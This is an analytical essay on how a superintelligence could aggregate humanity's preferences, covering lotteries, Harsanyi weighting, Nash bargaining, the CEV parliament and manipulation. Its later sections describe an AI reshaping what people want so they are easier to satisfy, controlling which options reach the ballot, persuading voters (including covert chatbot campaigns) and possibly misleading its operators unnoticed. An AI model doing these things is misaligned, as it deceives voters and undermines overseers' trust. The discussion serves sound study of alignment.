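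Brandl and Brandt (2021), in *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, show that an urn could approximate a maximal lottery without anyone collecting full rankings. The urn contains many balls, each labelled with an option. In each round, a randomly chosen person draws two balls and picks the option she prefers, which becomes the decision. She relabels the losing ball with the winning option and puts both back. Occasionally, someone gives a random ball a randomly chosen label, so that no option disappears for good. If the urn is large and these random changes are rare, the long-run frequency of each decision comes close to its probability in a maximal lottery, and the frequencies adjust if people change their minds. A superintelligence that makes thousands of small decisions a day could use something similar.

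The guarantee holds only in the long run. Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that over a limited number of rounds, the urn may make poor choices, including options that everyone would reject in favour of the same alternative. A vote on a superintelligence's permanent constitution has only one round. A rule with a 1% chance of a terrible result would give the coworkers about ten bad lunches in a thousand, but it would give humanity a 1% chance of a terrible future, with no later rounds to make up for it. Brandl and colleagues expect that lotteries would be highly controversial for choosing an American president, who serves eight years at most.

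When majority preferences form a cycle, a majority will prefer some other option to whichever one is chosen, so the losers' complaints aren't enough to reject a rule. Ranked pairs would ignore C's narrow win over A and choose A, although 60 of the 100 people prefer C. With the lottery, the average number who prefer another option is slightly higher, at 65.5. If it draws A, 60 people prefer C; if it draws B, 65 prefer A; and if it draws C, 75 prefer B. The average weights these numbers by the chance of each draw. But the lottery gives each side of the cycle a chance beforehand, which is the usual argument for drawing lots when people have similar claims to something they can't share.

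A more serious problem is that rankings don't show whether people could tolerate their last choice. The 40 people who rank C last may find it slightly dull or expect it to kill them, and the lottery gives C a 30% chance either way.

Small errors can also have large effects. Suppose some of the 35 people in the second row come to prefer A to C, while still ranking B first. If C beats A by 51 to 49, the lottery gives C a 37% chance. If two more people switch, A becomes the Condorcet winner and C has no chance. The models of the food-rescue participants got about one answer in six wrong, so a lottery based on predicted votes could easily get the majority between A and C wrong. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which uses these lotteries to compare AI models, proposes choosing the lottery that does best in the worst case over a range of plausible electorates. This reduces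 the risk of relying on one slightly wrong count, though somebody has to decide which electorates are plausible.

Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, argues that chance should play no part when there is a clear winner, because luck would then override what voters want. For an irreversible decision, it would be reasonable to go further and use chance only after other methods have failed. People could wait and vote again, if waiting is safe, or share instead of drawing lots. Brandl and colleagues point out that the probabilities in a lottery can also be treated as shares of time or money, so half of a superintelligence's resources could go to A's supporters, 20% to B's and 30% to C's. This wouldn't work if C allowed its supporters to build weapons that could kill everybody else. If people can neither wait nor share, a single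 draw may be the fairest method left, but only among options that practically everyone could accept.

### Lotteries over lotteries

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant thinks maximal lotteries sometimes randomize too little. Suppose three countries are deciding who will control a superintelligence. Each country values its own control at 1 and a rival's control at 0. They could also leave the AI off, which each values at 0.2. Leaving it off beats each country's control by two votes to one, so it is the Condorcet winner, and a maximal lottery picks it with certainty. But all three would rather draw lots, since a one in three chance of control is worth about 0.33 to each.

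Garrabrant's solution is to have voters compare lotteries. Each voter prefers the lottery with the higher average value to her, and the rule then finds a maximal lottery over all possible lotteries. Even the equal draw can lose such a vote, because two countries would prefer to split the chances between themselves and leave out the third. So the rule randomly picks one of many unequal lotteries, then draws the winner from it. The two draws together can give each country a one in three chance, and they never leave the AI switched off.

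The method requires people to say how much they like each option, not just rank them, and the result can depend heavily on these ratings. If each country values a rival's control at −1, because the rival might enslave it, then an equal draw is worth −0.33 to each, and leaving the AI off wins again. It would be alarming if a badly worded question determined whether there was a lottery for control of the world.

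When Garrabrant proposed his rule, nobody had proved that it always gives an answer. *Open Problem in Voting Theory* explains that an answer always exists when the ballot has a finite number of lotteries, for the same reason that maximal lotteries always exist. With infinitely many, the usual proofs fail because a tiny change in a lottery can abruptly switch a voter from one side to the other. A practical workaround is to allow only lotteries whose chances are multiples of, say, 1%. In one trial with three options, using finer steps changed the final chances by at most 0.3 percentage points. A later post, *(Geometrically) Maximal Lottery-Lotteries Exist*, sets out to prove that an answer exists under a modified definition.

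### Simpler disagreements and richer ballots

One of the two ways to avoid Arrow's problem without using chance works when people's preferences follow a pattern that rules out cycles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three bears sharing a pot of porridge. Papa likes it as hot as possible, Mama likes it as cold as possible, and Baby likes it warm but prefers hot to cold. Each bear has a favourite temperature and is less happy the further the porridge is from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed that when an odd number of voters have preferences like this, majority voting never produces a cycle and the middle voter's favourite wins, which in this example is Baby's warm porridge.

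The options for the pace of AI development fit on a line from stopping through slow to fast, but people's preferences may not follow that line. Some may want to race if their country can win and otherwise to stop everyone, and may think a partial slowdown is worst because it hands the lead to a rival. If a third of voters rank fast, stop, slow, another third rank stop, slow, fast, and the rest rank slow, fast, stop, then majorities prefer fast to stop, stop to slow, and slow to fast, which is a cycle. Preferences about a superintelligence's goals are even less likely to fit on one line, because people disagree about privacy, equality, religion and animals all at once. Some evidence suggests that discussion brings preferences closer to a single line, which is another reason to let people deliberate before they vote. Voting on one question at a time also helps when the questions are separate.

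The other way is to ask for more than a ranking. Voters could grade each draft as good, acceptable or terrible, and the draft with the highest median grade would win. With an odd number of voters, this method meets all of Arrow's conditions, once they are restated for grades. Arrow said in a 2012 interview that his theorem did not cover this kind of ballot.

Suppose that in the 55 to 45 example, the 55 grade A good and B acceptable, while the 45 grade B good and A terrible. A still wins, because its middle grade is good and B's is acceptable, even though 45 people expect a disaster. The grades at least show how strongly those people object, which the rankings didn't. A constitution could bar any draft that more than, say, a tenth of voters called terrible, and B would then win.

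Grades help only if people mean roughly the same thing by them. One voter may call a draft terrible because it would end his way of life, and another because it would raise her taxes. If meanings might differ this much, grades contain no more information than rankings, and a close variant of Arrow's theorem applies.

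## Weighing strength of preference and bargaining

Asking people about gambles measures the strength of their preferences more exactly than asking them for grades. Suppose a voter likes draft A best, then B, then C. She can have B for certain, or a gamble that gives her A with some probability and C otherwise. If she finds the two options equally good when A's chance is 70%, then B is worth 0.7 to her on a scale where A is worth 1 and C is worth 0. Another voter with the same ranking might take the gamble whenever A's chance is above 10%, which would make B worth only 0.1 to him. Economists call these numbers utilities.

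### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under a few assumptions, there is only one way to combine such numbers. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies a version of his result to an AI that serves everyone. The post assumes that each person prefers whichever gamble has the higher average utility, and that the AI chooses between gambles in the same way, using a utility scale of its own. It also assumes that the AI prefers one option to another whenever everybody does, and that there is at least one pair of options on which everybody agrees. The AI must then maximise

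w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where u₁ is the first person's utility, w₁ is a fixed weight that determines how much it counts, and so on for all n people.

An AI that cares about equality as well as total utility can refuse a gamble that everyone wants. Suppose two people can either have a utility of 0.45 each for certain or toss a coin, with the winner getting 1 and the loser 0. Both prefer the toss, which is worth 0.5 to each on average. The AI adds up their utilities and subtracts half the gap between them. It scores either result of the toss as 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the certain option as 0.9, so it chooses the certain option. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the AI should judge a gamble by people's prospects beforehand or by what they end up with. Harsanyi's assumptions favour judging by prospects, and someone who cares about the loser may reject them for that reason.

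Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) points out that Mill and Sidgwick assumed well-being should be added up, while Harsanyi argued for it with a theorem. Sen thought the theorem had little to do with utilitarianism, a dispute that Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) revisit. A utility of 0.7 records which gambles a person would accept, and a cautious person may refuse a gamble that a bold person would take, even if both would be equally happy with each result. According to *Fair Utilitarianism*, Sen and the economist John Weymark both held that treating these numbers as levels of well-being needs a separate argument.

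The theorem also doesn't determine the weights, so an AI could satisfy its conditions while giving one person nearly all the weight and everyone else almost none.

### Putting people on a common scale

Choosing the weights is difficult because utilities have no natural unit. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by ten leaves every choice she would make the same, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves the weather the same. But it makes her count ten times as much in a sum. Suppose three people score two options:

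| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 6 |
| Carla | 0 | 3 |
| Total of the raw scores | 10 | 9 |
| Total with each person's range set to one | 1 | 2 |

X wins if the AI adds up the raw scores. Y wins by 2 to 1 if the AI first rescales the scores so that each person's worst option is worth 0 and their best is worth 1, an idea Arrow credited to Abraham Kaplan. Adding raw scores rewards people for using large numbers, but rescaling treats all three people as caring equally, which would be a bad mistake if X saved Ann's life and Y only gave Ben and Carla a nicer view.

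Rescaling also lets an unpopular option change the result. If we add an option Z that Ann scores 0, Ben −54 and Carla −27, Ben's range becomes 60 and Carla's becomes 30. The difference between X and Y is then a tenth of each of their ranges, so X gets 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.8, Y gets 2 and Z gets 0. An AI that wrote the ballot could make X win by adding a very unpopular option. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a guide for engineers who automate the sharing of scarce resources, gives a similar case in which two options tie until people change their scores for a third.

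Another method uses all of a person's scores instead of only the highest and lowest. The AI rescales everyone's scores to have the same variance, which is the average squared distance of a person's scores from their mean. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues that this is the most plausible way to give everyone "equal say". With only X and Y on the ballot, Y wins, as it does when everyone's range is set to one.

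When there are a great many options, this rescaling can give one person with strange preferences complete control. Cederborg (*A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, 2025) imagines a man who gives the highest score to exactly one outcome and the lowest to all the others. With a million options, his scores hardly vary, so rescaling stretches them until his favourite is about 1,000 points above everything else. For an ordinary person who likes half the options and dislikes the other half, the gap is 2 points. The man can therefore outvote 499 ordinary people who all hate his favourite. If the options are the 2 × 10^90 possible constitutions with 300 yes-or-no clauses, he can outvote everyone alive.

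Setting each person's range to one stops him, because his favourite is then only one point above the rest. Designers could also measure the range over everything a superintelligence could do, so that nobody could widen it by adding options to the ballot. But the difference between an ordinary life and a very good one might then be tiny, because the range would include the worst thing a superintelligence could do to someone.

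### When people expect different things

Harsanyi's fixed weights also depend on everyone agreeing about how likely each result is. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) show what happens when people disagree. Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, and neither cares about the colour.

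If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it promises to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the promise. But a robot with fixed weights has no reason to keep the promise once it sees the cake. The colour doesn't affect how much either of them would enjoy the cake, so the robot would divide a red cake the same way as a green one.

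Critch and Russell prove that to avoid passing up such deals, the robot must multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot then observes. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the ratio of their weights becomes 0.9 to 0.1, so Alice counts nine times as much as Bob and gets the whole cake. Over a long period the shift can be extreme. If two countries start with equal weights, and one gives a probability of 0.9 to each of ten events that happen while the other gives each 0.6, the first ends up with about 58 times the second's weight.

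The promise appeals to both only because at least one of them is wrong about the chance of a red cake. Whatever that chance is, the promise produces a total of 30, while cutting the cake in half produces 40. An AI that corrected people's beliefs first, as CEV would, could avoid this waste, because Alice and Bob would no longer want to bet. But Critch and Russell consider two nations that will race to build separate AIs if they can't agree to share one. Each will be more willing to share if it expects to be proved right, so some waste may be worth accepting. They note that both nations must keep to the deal after one has lost its bets, and a nation left with less than 2% of the weight would have little reason to.

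### Bargaining and the disagreement point

A reader's comment on the post about Harsanyi's theorem describes another problem with sums. One agent wants 90% of the universe turned into paperclips, another wants 90% turned into staples, and each values success at 1 and anything else at 0. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. Maximizing a weighted sum gives everything to the agent with the larger weight, so the other would rather fight. If the weights are equal, the sum is the same whether the AI makes paperclips, makes staples or tosses a coin to decide, so the AI has no reason to choose the coin toss. But the coin toss is the only one of these options that both agents prefer to fighting.

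The mathematician John Nash's solution to bargaining problems, published in 1950, does choose the coin. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails, and picks the outcome that maximises the product of everyone's gains over it:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ),

where d₁ is what the first party gets without a deal. Here each agent gets 0.3 by fighting. A fair coin gives each a gain of 0.2, and the product is 0.04. A 60% chance of paperclips gives gains of 0.3 and 0.1, and the product is only 0.03. If some parties are entitled to more influence than others, the formula raises each gain to a power equal to that party's weight.

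The product doesn't require a common scale. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla all get 0 if they fail to agree, and they can settle on a lottery that picks X with probability p and Y otherwise. The product is 10p × 6(1 − p) × 3(1 − p), which is largest when p is a third. If Ann multiplied her scores by 100, the product would be 100 times as large for every value of p, so the best p would still be a third. Hall and colleagues explain that a sum needs a common unit for everyone's gains, while Nash's product needs a benchmark to measure gains from.

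That benchmark strongly affects the outcome. If Ann can count on 5 without a deal, the probability of X rises from a third to two thirds, though nobody's scores for X or Y have changed. She has less to gain from agreeing, so she can hold out for more. She can also get more if she is able to make the others worse off when there is no deal. Suppose two countries are dividing 100 units of a superintelligence's output. If both get nothing without a deal, they split it 50 to 50. If the first can inflict damage worth 40 units on the second when talks fail, the split becomes 70 to 30. If it can inflict damage worth 100, it gets all the output.

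Bargaining is closely related to adding up people's preferences. Diffractor, in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, explains that any bargain that nobody could improve without hurting somebody else also maximises some weighted sum, and that one can work backwards from the bargain to find how much each person counted. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, tested Nash's method on conflicts between moral theories instead of people, and tentatively preferred one version of the sum. In the published version, they call it an open question which method is better.

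### A parliament of delegates

Bostrom also had moral theories in mind when he suggested the parliamentary model. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) works it out in more detail. In the paper's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives a 40% probability to the view that only human welfare matters, 30% to a view that counts pigs but not clams, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to one that forbids pork. She imagines a parliament of 100 delegates, in which each view has seats in proportion to its probability.

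If Kira followed the most probable view, she would order the pie. Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on lentil curry, which most of them don't rank first but none strongly opposes. The delegates bargain because of proportional chances voting, under which an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning. This gives even a large majority a reason to want a small group's votes, which the group can offer to cast for a compromise.

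A lottery might still pick something that nearly everyone rejects. Newberry and Ord therefore suggest that the delegates bargain and vote as though a lottery will decide, but that the option with the most votes wins. Delegates in a real parliament would soon notice this, but in an imagined one we can stipulate that they don't.

Yudkowsky adopted the parliamentary model to settle disagreements within CEV, with a delegate for each person instead of each theory. One of Cederborg's examples shows its appeal. Suppose 51% of people agree about everything and would find it mildly pleasant if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Hurting them is then the Condorcet winner, so ranked pairs and maximal lotteries both choose it. In the parliament, the 49% have nearly an even chance of getting whatever they vote for, so the majority would gladly give up its mild pleasure in exchange for a concession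 from them.

### How a hateful minority could take everything

The parliament also gives extra power to anyone who wants to hurt other people, as Cederborg (2023) argued in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. If bargaining fails, the delegates expect the AI to do what a randomly chosen person wants, which makes that person a dictator. Suppose 1% of people would use this power to create a hell worth −100 to everyone else, while the other 99% would create a world worth +1 to one another. An ordinary person's prospects without a deal are then

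0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01.

She would rather have nothing, which is worth 0. The 1% can therefore demand that the AI use all its resources as they want in return for not creating hell.

People who want to do less harm can demand less. If the 1%'s favourite outcome were worth −10 to everyone else, an ordinary person could expect 0.89 without a deal, so the 1% could demand at most 11% of the resources. At −50, they could demand 51%. If a superintelligence could devise something worth −10,000, an ordinary person could expect about −99 without a deal, and would accept a guaranteed fate nearly as bad as the original hell. Cederborg imagines fanatics who want the AI to punish heretics as severely as possible. The heretics' delegates vote for a lesser but still horrific punishment to avoid a small chance of the worst one.

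A reader's comment on the 2023 post suggests that the problem would also arise among five people with some cake, one of whom is a sadist who likes spanking. Suppose that any of the other four, as dictator, would share the cake, which is worth 1 to each of them, and that the sadist would spank them, which is worth −4 to each. If the dictator is chosen at random, each of the four has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0, so they would do no worse by giving the sadist all the cake instead.

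In his 2023 note on Arbital's page, Yudkowsky agreed that this was "more-than-sufficient reason" not to bargain from a random dictator. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably clever enough to implement CEV. Cederborg points out that many people sincerely believe heretics deserve eternal torture, so we can't count on a CEV containing no fanatics just because people would have thought enough to abandon their hatred. Cederborg also notes that the more harm the AI can do, the fewer fanatics it takes to cause the problem.

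The calculation gives the most the 1% could demand, but they might settle for less. How much they get depends on where the parties start and how they divide the gains from agreeing.

### Choosing a different disagreement point

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three disagreement points: a random dictator, each party's worst outcome, and doing nothing. The table shows the result of Nash's formula for each, with every person weighted equally. The calculations assume that, apart from hell, both groups value the AI's resources in proportion to the share they get, with the full amount worth 1.

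| If bargaining fails | Share the 1% get if hell is worth −100 | Share they get if hell is worth −10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI does nothing and everyone gets 0 | 1% | 1% |
| A random person becomes dictator | 2% | 100% |
| Everyone gets their own worst outcome | 100% | 100% |

If the AI stays inactive when bargaining fails, the 1% do badly because they need everyone else's agreement to use its power. This looks like the best of the three starting points, but it favours people who are already doing well. A healthy billionaire can refuse a deal more easily than someone dying of a disease the AI could cure. A comment on the post about Harsanyi's theorem gives a worse case, in which a kidnapper has enslaved someone. Freeing the slave would make the kidnapper worse off, so he can refuse any deal that does this or demand compensation.

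Designers could instead keep the random dictator but let the delegates vote only for changes that make nobody worse off. Cederborg replies that among billions of people, anything a powerful AI does, including doing nothing, will make somebody worse off, so the delegates would have no options left. This is slightly too strong if the baseline is leaving the AI off, since that option makes nobody worse off than the baseline. But practically no other option would qualify, so the AI would be useless.

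Removing the lottery altogether would disarm the 1%, but it would also let the 51% hurt the 49% again.

### Threats and sincere wishes to harm

A bargaining rule could also be designed to resist threats. It would set the disagreement point at what people would do if nobody could be made to give in, which leaves out any harm they would inflict only to get a better deal. In the example of the two countries, if the first had no other reason to damage the second, being able to do so would gain it nothing, and the split would return to 50 to 50.

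A rule that ignores only tactical threats would still count the preferences of Cederborg's fanatics, who would create hell even if nobody were listening. Yudkowsky stresses in his note that the problem comes from people who genuinely prefer to harm others, not from people who say so as a tactic.

The AI could also ignore sincere wishes to harm. Unlike barring cruel people from voting, this would still give the 1% a say on everything else. In Cederborg's own version, proposed in 2023, the AI would count a preference about Steve only if it amounted to concern for his well-being, or if he would approve of the AI counting it. The fanatics could no longer vote to punish Steve, so his delegate would not have to bargain with them to prevent it.

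The condition about well-being is the weak point. An inquisitor may sincerely believe that torture will save Steve's soul, and so want it for Steve's own good. The AI could correct this belief if it were false, but it would also need a view of what is good for Steve, which is part of what people disagree about. The rule also doesn't stop people from harming Steve without thinking about him. Someone who wanted to cover the Earth with computers would have no preference about Steve, but carrying out that wish would leave him nowhere to live. Cederborg describes each person's influence over the preferences that concern them as necessary but not sufficient for safety, which seems right.

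### Whether every AI that serves a group has this flaw

Cederborg claims more broadly that no AI that does what a group wants can give people this influence. His example is Dave, who cracks his knuckles and wants to remain someone who enjoys it. The other billions of people would like the AI to change him so that he no longer enjoys it. Everyone feels equally strongly, they agree about everything else, and nobody has any view about personal freedom. An AI that does what the group wants must change Dave, so it can't also give him a real say over preferences about himself, which would require leaving him alone.

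Cederborg compares groups with bodies to explain why people miss this. A man named Gregg might want to upload his mind to a computer and let his body die. An AI that helped him would kill all his cells, but nobody would conclude that it had misunderstood Gregg. Similarly, an AI could do exactly what humanity wants, under some definition, and be terrible for each human. There is also no separate being called humanity that could object to a bad definition.

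Like Sen's theorem, the example shows that group wishes and individual control can conflict. But the broader conclusion depends partly on what counts as serving a group. A country whose constitution stops voters from regulating knuckles is still a democracy in the ordinary sense. An AI that followed public votes on most things but left Dave alone would avoid the flaw, even if Cederborg would no longer describe it as doing what the group wants. His argument therefore supports putting some rights outside the vote more strongly than it supports rejecting collective choice.

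Those rights would have to be narrower than control over every preference about oneself. A murderer would prefer not to be locked up, and would never approve of what his victims' families want for him.

A commenter on the 2025 post doubts that any of this is urgent, arguing that developers will probably first build an AI that follows instructions, both because that is easier than building one that pursues everyone's values and because they would rather it served their own goals. Cederborg answers that an instruction-following AI may only be the first step, as it is in Arbital's plan for CEV. A coalition of governments that controlled one could later decide to build an AI that acts for all humanity.

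Cederborg also doubts that the first AI could be trusted to choose the procedure for the second because, as Baum also argued, humanity has no single view for it to discover. The first AI could still help by informing its operators. If they asked what a parliament with a random dictator would lead to, and it truthfully answered that 1% of people would control everything, they would presumably look for another procedure. Cederborg worries that designers may fail to define what it means to explain something to a person, so the AI could mislead its operators without anyone noticing. An AI that follows instructions makes the question less urgent if its explanations are reliable and its operators wait for them before building anything permanent.

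## Manipulation by voters, designers and the AI

When 100 people honestly ranked three draft constitutions under the Borda count, B won even though 55 of them preferred A. Those 55 could have made A win by lying about their rankings.

### Voters who misreport their rankings

The 55 voters really rank A first, B second and C third. If they swap B and C on their ballots, each takes a point from B and gives it to C.

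| Borda totals | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 110 | 145 | 45 |
| The 55 falsely rank C above B | 110 | 90 | 100 |
| The 45 also lie and rank C first | 110 | 45 | 145 |

B starts 35 points ahead of A, so 36 voters can make A win by lying. The 45 voters who rank A last can retaliate by moving C to the top of their ballots. C then wins, although all 100 people prefer B to C.

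A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their views. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that hardly any voting rules are strategyproof. A rule that picks one winner from people's rankings without using chance can be strategyproof only if it always adopts one particular voter's first choice or always picks the winner from the same two options. Every other such rule, including instant runoff and ranked pairs, sometimes gives a voter a reason to lie.

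Random ballot is exempt from the theorem because it uses chance. If the organisers draw your ballot, they adopt your first choice, so you can only lose by naming something else. But they might draw an extremist's ballot and have to adopt that person's first choice.

Voters need a rough idea of how others will vote before they can benefit from misreporting their preferences, which gives large elections some protection. AI may weaken that protection, because a model that predicts everyone's ballot can also work out which misreport would serve its owner best. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) sets out a test of this ability using 600 elections in which the researchers already know every misreport that would help a voter. If AI proxies voted for people and each tried to get its owner the best result, misreporting could become routine.

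### Changing the voters or the procedure

*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) defines manipulation as any action that changes society's combined values in a direction the manipulator prefers, so lying on a ballot is only one form of it. The paper distinguishes manipulating a procedure's design from manipulating its use, and gives examples for standing, measurement and aggregation.

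| | Design | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Give only allies a vote | Kill rivals |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
| Aggregation | Gerrymander | None, since Baum treats tampering with the count as a change to the design |

Manipulation by designers can be hard to detect, because they can usually defend several choices on principle. A designer who had seen a poll of the 23 voters at the start could choose the winner by choosing the rule, and then give a good argument for that rule. Fixing the rule before anyone knows how people will vote would help. Outsiders can also interfere with the design by hacking the system or deceiving the people who build it.

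Baum's main example of manipulation once the AI is in use is someone who wants it to adopt his ethical views and kills everyone who holds different ones. Suppose 100 people vote on A against B, the AI follows the majority of those alive, and A wins by 55 to 45. If B's supporters kill 11 of A's, B wins by 45 to 44. The AI's rule gives it no reason to object, because the rule counts the views people hold now and ignores how they became the majority.

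The reward for manipulating who gets a say in a superintelligence's values would be enormous. Baum imagines one country that invests in AI research and another that invests in weapons. The first builds a superintelligence and gives everyone alive a say. The second then kills everybody in the first, so the AI serves only the survivors. The attackers might also miscalculate and destroy themselves, as countries considering nuclear war could have done before anyone knew about nuclear winter.

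Past killings have already changed whose views would be counted. Baum points out that Indigenous peoples would be a much larger share of the world's population today if not for genocide. They tend to value nonhumans and future generations more than other people do, so a count of present views gives those values less weight than it otherwise would.

### Why a vote cannot judge its own manipulation

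Baum's definition also covers influence that most people welcome. An ethics course changes students' values, and the campaign for women's suffrage changed who could vote. An AI therefore needs some standard for telling good influence from bad.

The standard can't come from the vote, because manipulation changes the result. After the killings, B's supporters are a majority of the survivors and could vote to approve what they did. People may be grateful afterwards for forced re-education, just as they may be grateful for a fair debate that changed their minds.

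Most democracies have outlawed murder, so an AI could classify the killings as wrong because they broke a law that people had already chosen. But Baum notes that this fails if someone builds the AI under a dictatorship, where nobody voted for the laws. And if standing belongs to living adults, the AI did count everyone with standing, so the killings can't be faulted for leaving anyone out. The objection to killing then has to come from an ethical view that doesn't depend on any vote.

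Baum takes this as a reason not to rely on social choice alone. One of his suggestions is an AI that mainly maximises the well-being people experience, and follows their views when doing so would reduce that well-being only slightly. That seems to impose more than the problem requires. A short list of forbidden methods, such as killing, threats and fraud, would cover the worst cases, and people who disagree about what makes life good could still accept it. The list wouldn't settle whether political advertising, for example, is fair.

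CEV might undo some propaganda by working out what people would want if they knew it was false. It would do nothing for the dead, unless somebody had recorded their views.

### An AI that changes what people want

An AI told to satisfy people's wishes can do so by changing the wishes. Suppose 60 of 100 people want a house, which takes five units of resources to build, and 40 want a flat, which takes one. With 100 units, the AI can build all 40 flats and 12 houses, which satisfies 52 people. If it first persuades everyone to want a flat, it can satisfy all 100. Something similar can happen without AI. Gabriel discusses poor people who have adapted to poverty by wanting less, which few would call a success for their society.

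Manipulation can be unintentional. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* points out that recommendation algorithms that maximise engagement polarise people as a by-product. Publishing a prediction of a vote can also change the result, for instance if news that one side is losing brings more of its supporters to the polls. A virtual democracy that published its predictions could therefore make them wrong.

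The AI could also control which options people vote on, without changing what they want. Clone-resistant rules prevent some of this manipulation, but no rule can choose a good draft that the AI left off the ballot.

### How persuasive AI is

The most direct way to manipulate a vote is to talk to the voters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. In the first of these experiments, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

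| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | Points by which AI beat them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After practising against the AI that had beaten them, they still lost to it, but by a smaller margin. In the final experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and AI raised more than three times as much extra money as professional canvassers.

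The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making false claims.

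These results are alarming for a vote informed by AI. Among participants who began by opposing a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI. If 55 of 100 voters opposed a proposal and all 55 had such a conversation, about 26 would switch at that rate, and the proposal would pass easily. The effect on attitudes faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. That is reassuring if people vote every year, but much less so if they vote on a permanent constitution only once, the day after the conversation.

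Giving both sides equally persuasive AIs wouldn't entirely solve this. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies supplying the AIs could still favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Models also differ in how persuasive they are. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

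These participants had agreed to discuss politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied people who used a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built the chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks, they secretly told it to argue against some participants' views on a universal basic income, but only when the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unaltered chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

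The hidden campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, this would have meant a shift of about 1 percentage point from the hidden campaign and 21 from the open conversation, though the 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero. The main obstacle for the hidden campaign was a lack of opportunities to raise the subject, which had come up for only a third of its participants after five weeks. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics, but 40% still never saw the subject mentioned.

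A company that wanted to swing a vote through everyday chatbot use would therefore probably achieve little. But an AI that briefs voters has many opportunities to persuade them, because people come to it to discuss the question. A smaller test within the study is closer to this case. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either gave a balanced view or made a favourable case. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, five times the effect of the hidden campaign, and much of the difference remained three weeks later. A superintelligence would presumably persuade people better than any of these models, and might also be good at creating opportunities to do so.

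### Dishonest feedback in training

The annotators who compare outputs for RLHF can lie too. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) compares a strategic annotator to a customer who misstates his location so that a company will build closer to him. Suppose five customers live 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 kilometres along a road, and the company builds at the average of the distances they report. If they all answer honestly, the company builds at 4 kilometres. If the last customer claims to live at 40, the average becomes 10, and the company builds where he lives.

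*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how the same trick works on an AI. In everyday terms, its example has one annotator who cares only about accuracy and another who cares only about politeness. The AI can give a balanced answer worth 0.5 to each, or a blunt one worth 0.75 to the first and nothing to the second. The balanced answer wins on total score, 1 to 0.75. But if the first annotator pretends to dislike politeness as much as he likes accuracy, his apparent score for the balanced answer falls to zero, and the blunt answer wins by 0.75 to 0.5.

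Two existing training methods designed for people who disagree are provably vulnerable to annotators who lie about their preferences. With one of these methods, a single dishonest annotator can make the result almost as bad as possible in the worst case. But full protection against lying can greatly reduce the quality of the result. A proof using the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that any strategyproof method can do as badly as 1/k of the best possible result, where k is the number of annotators, or 1% with 100 annotators.

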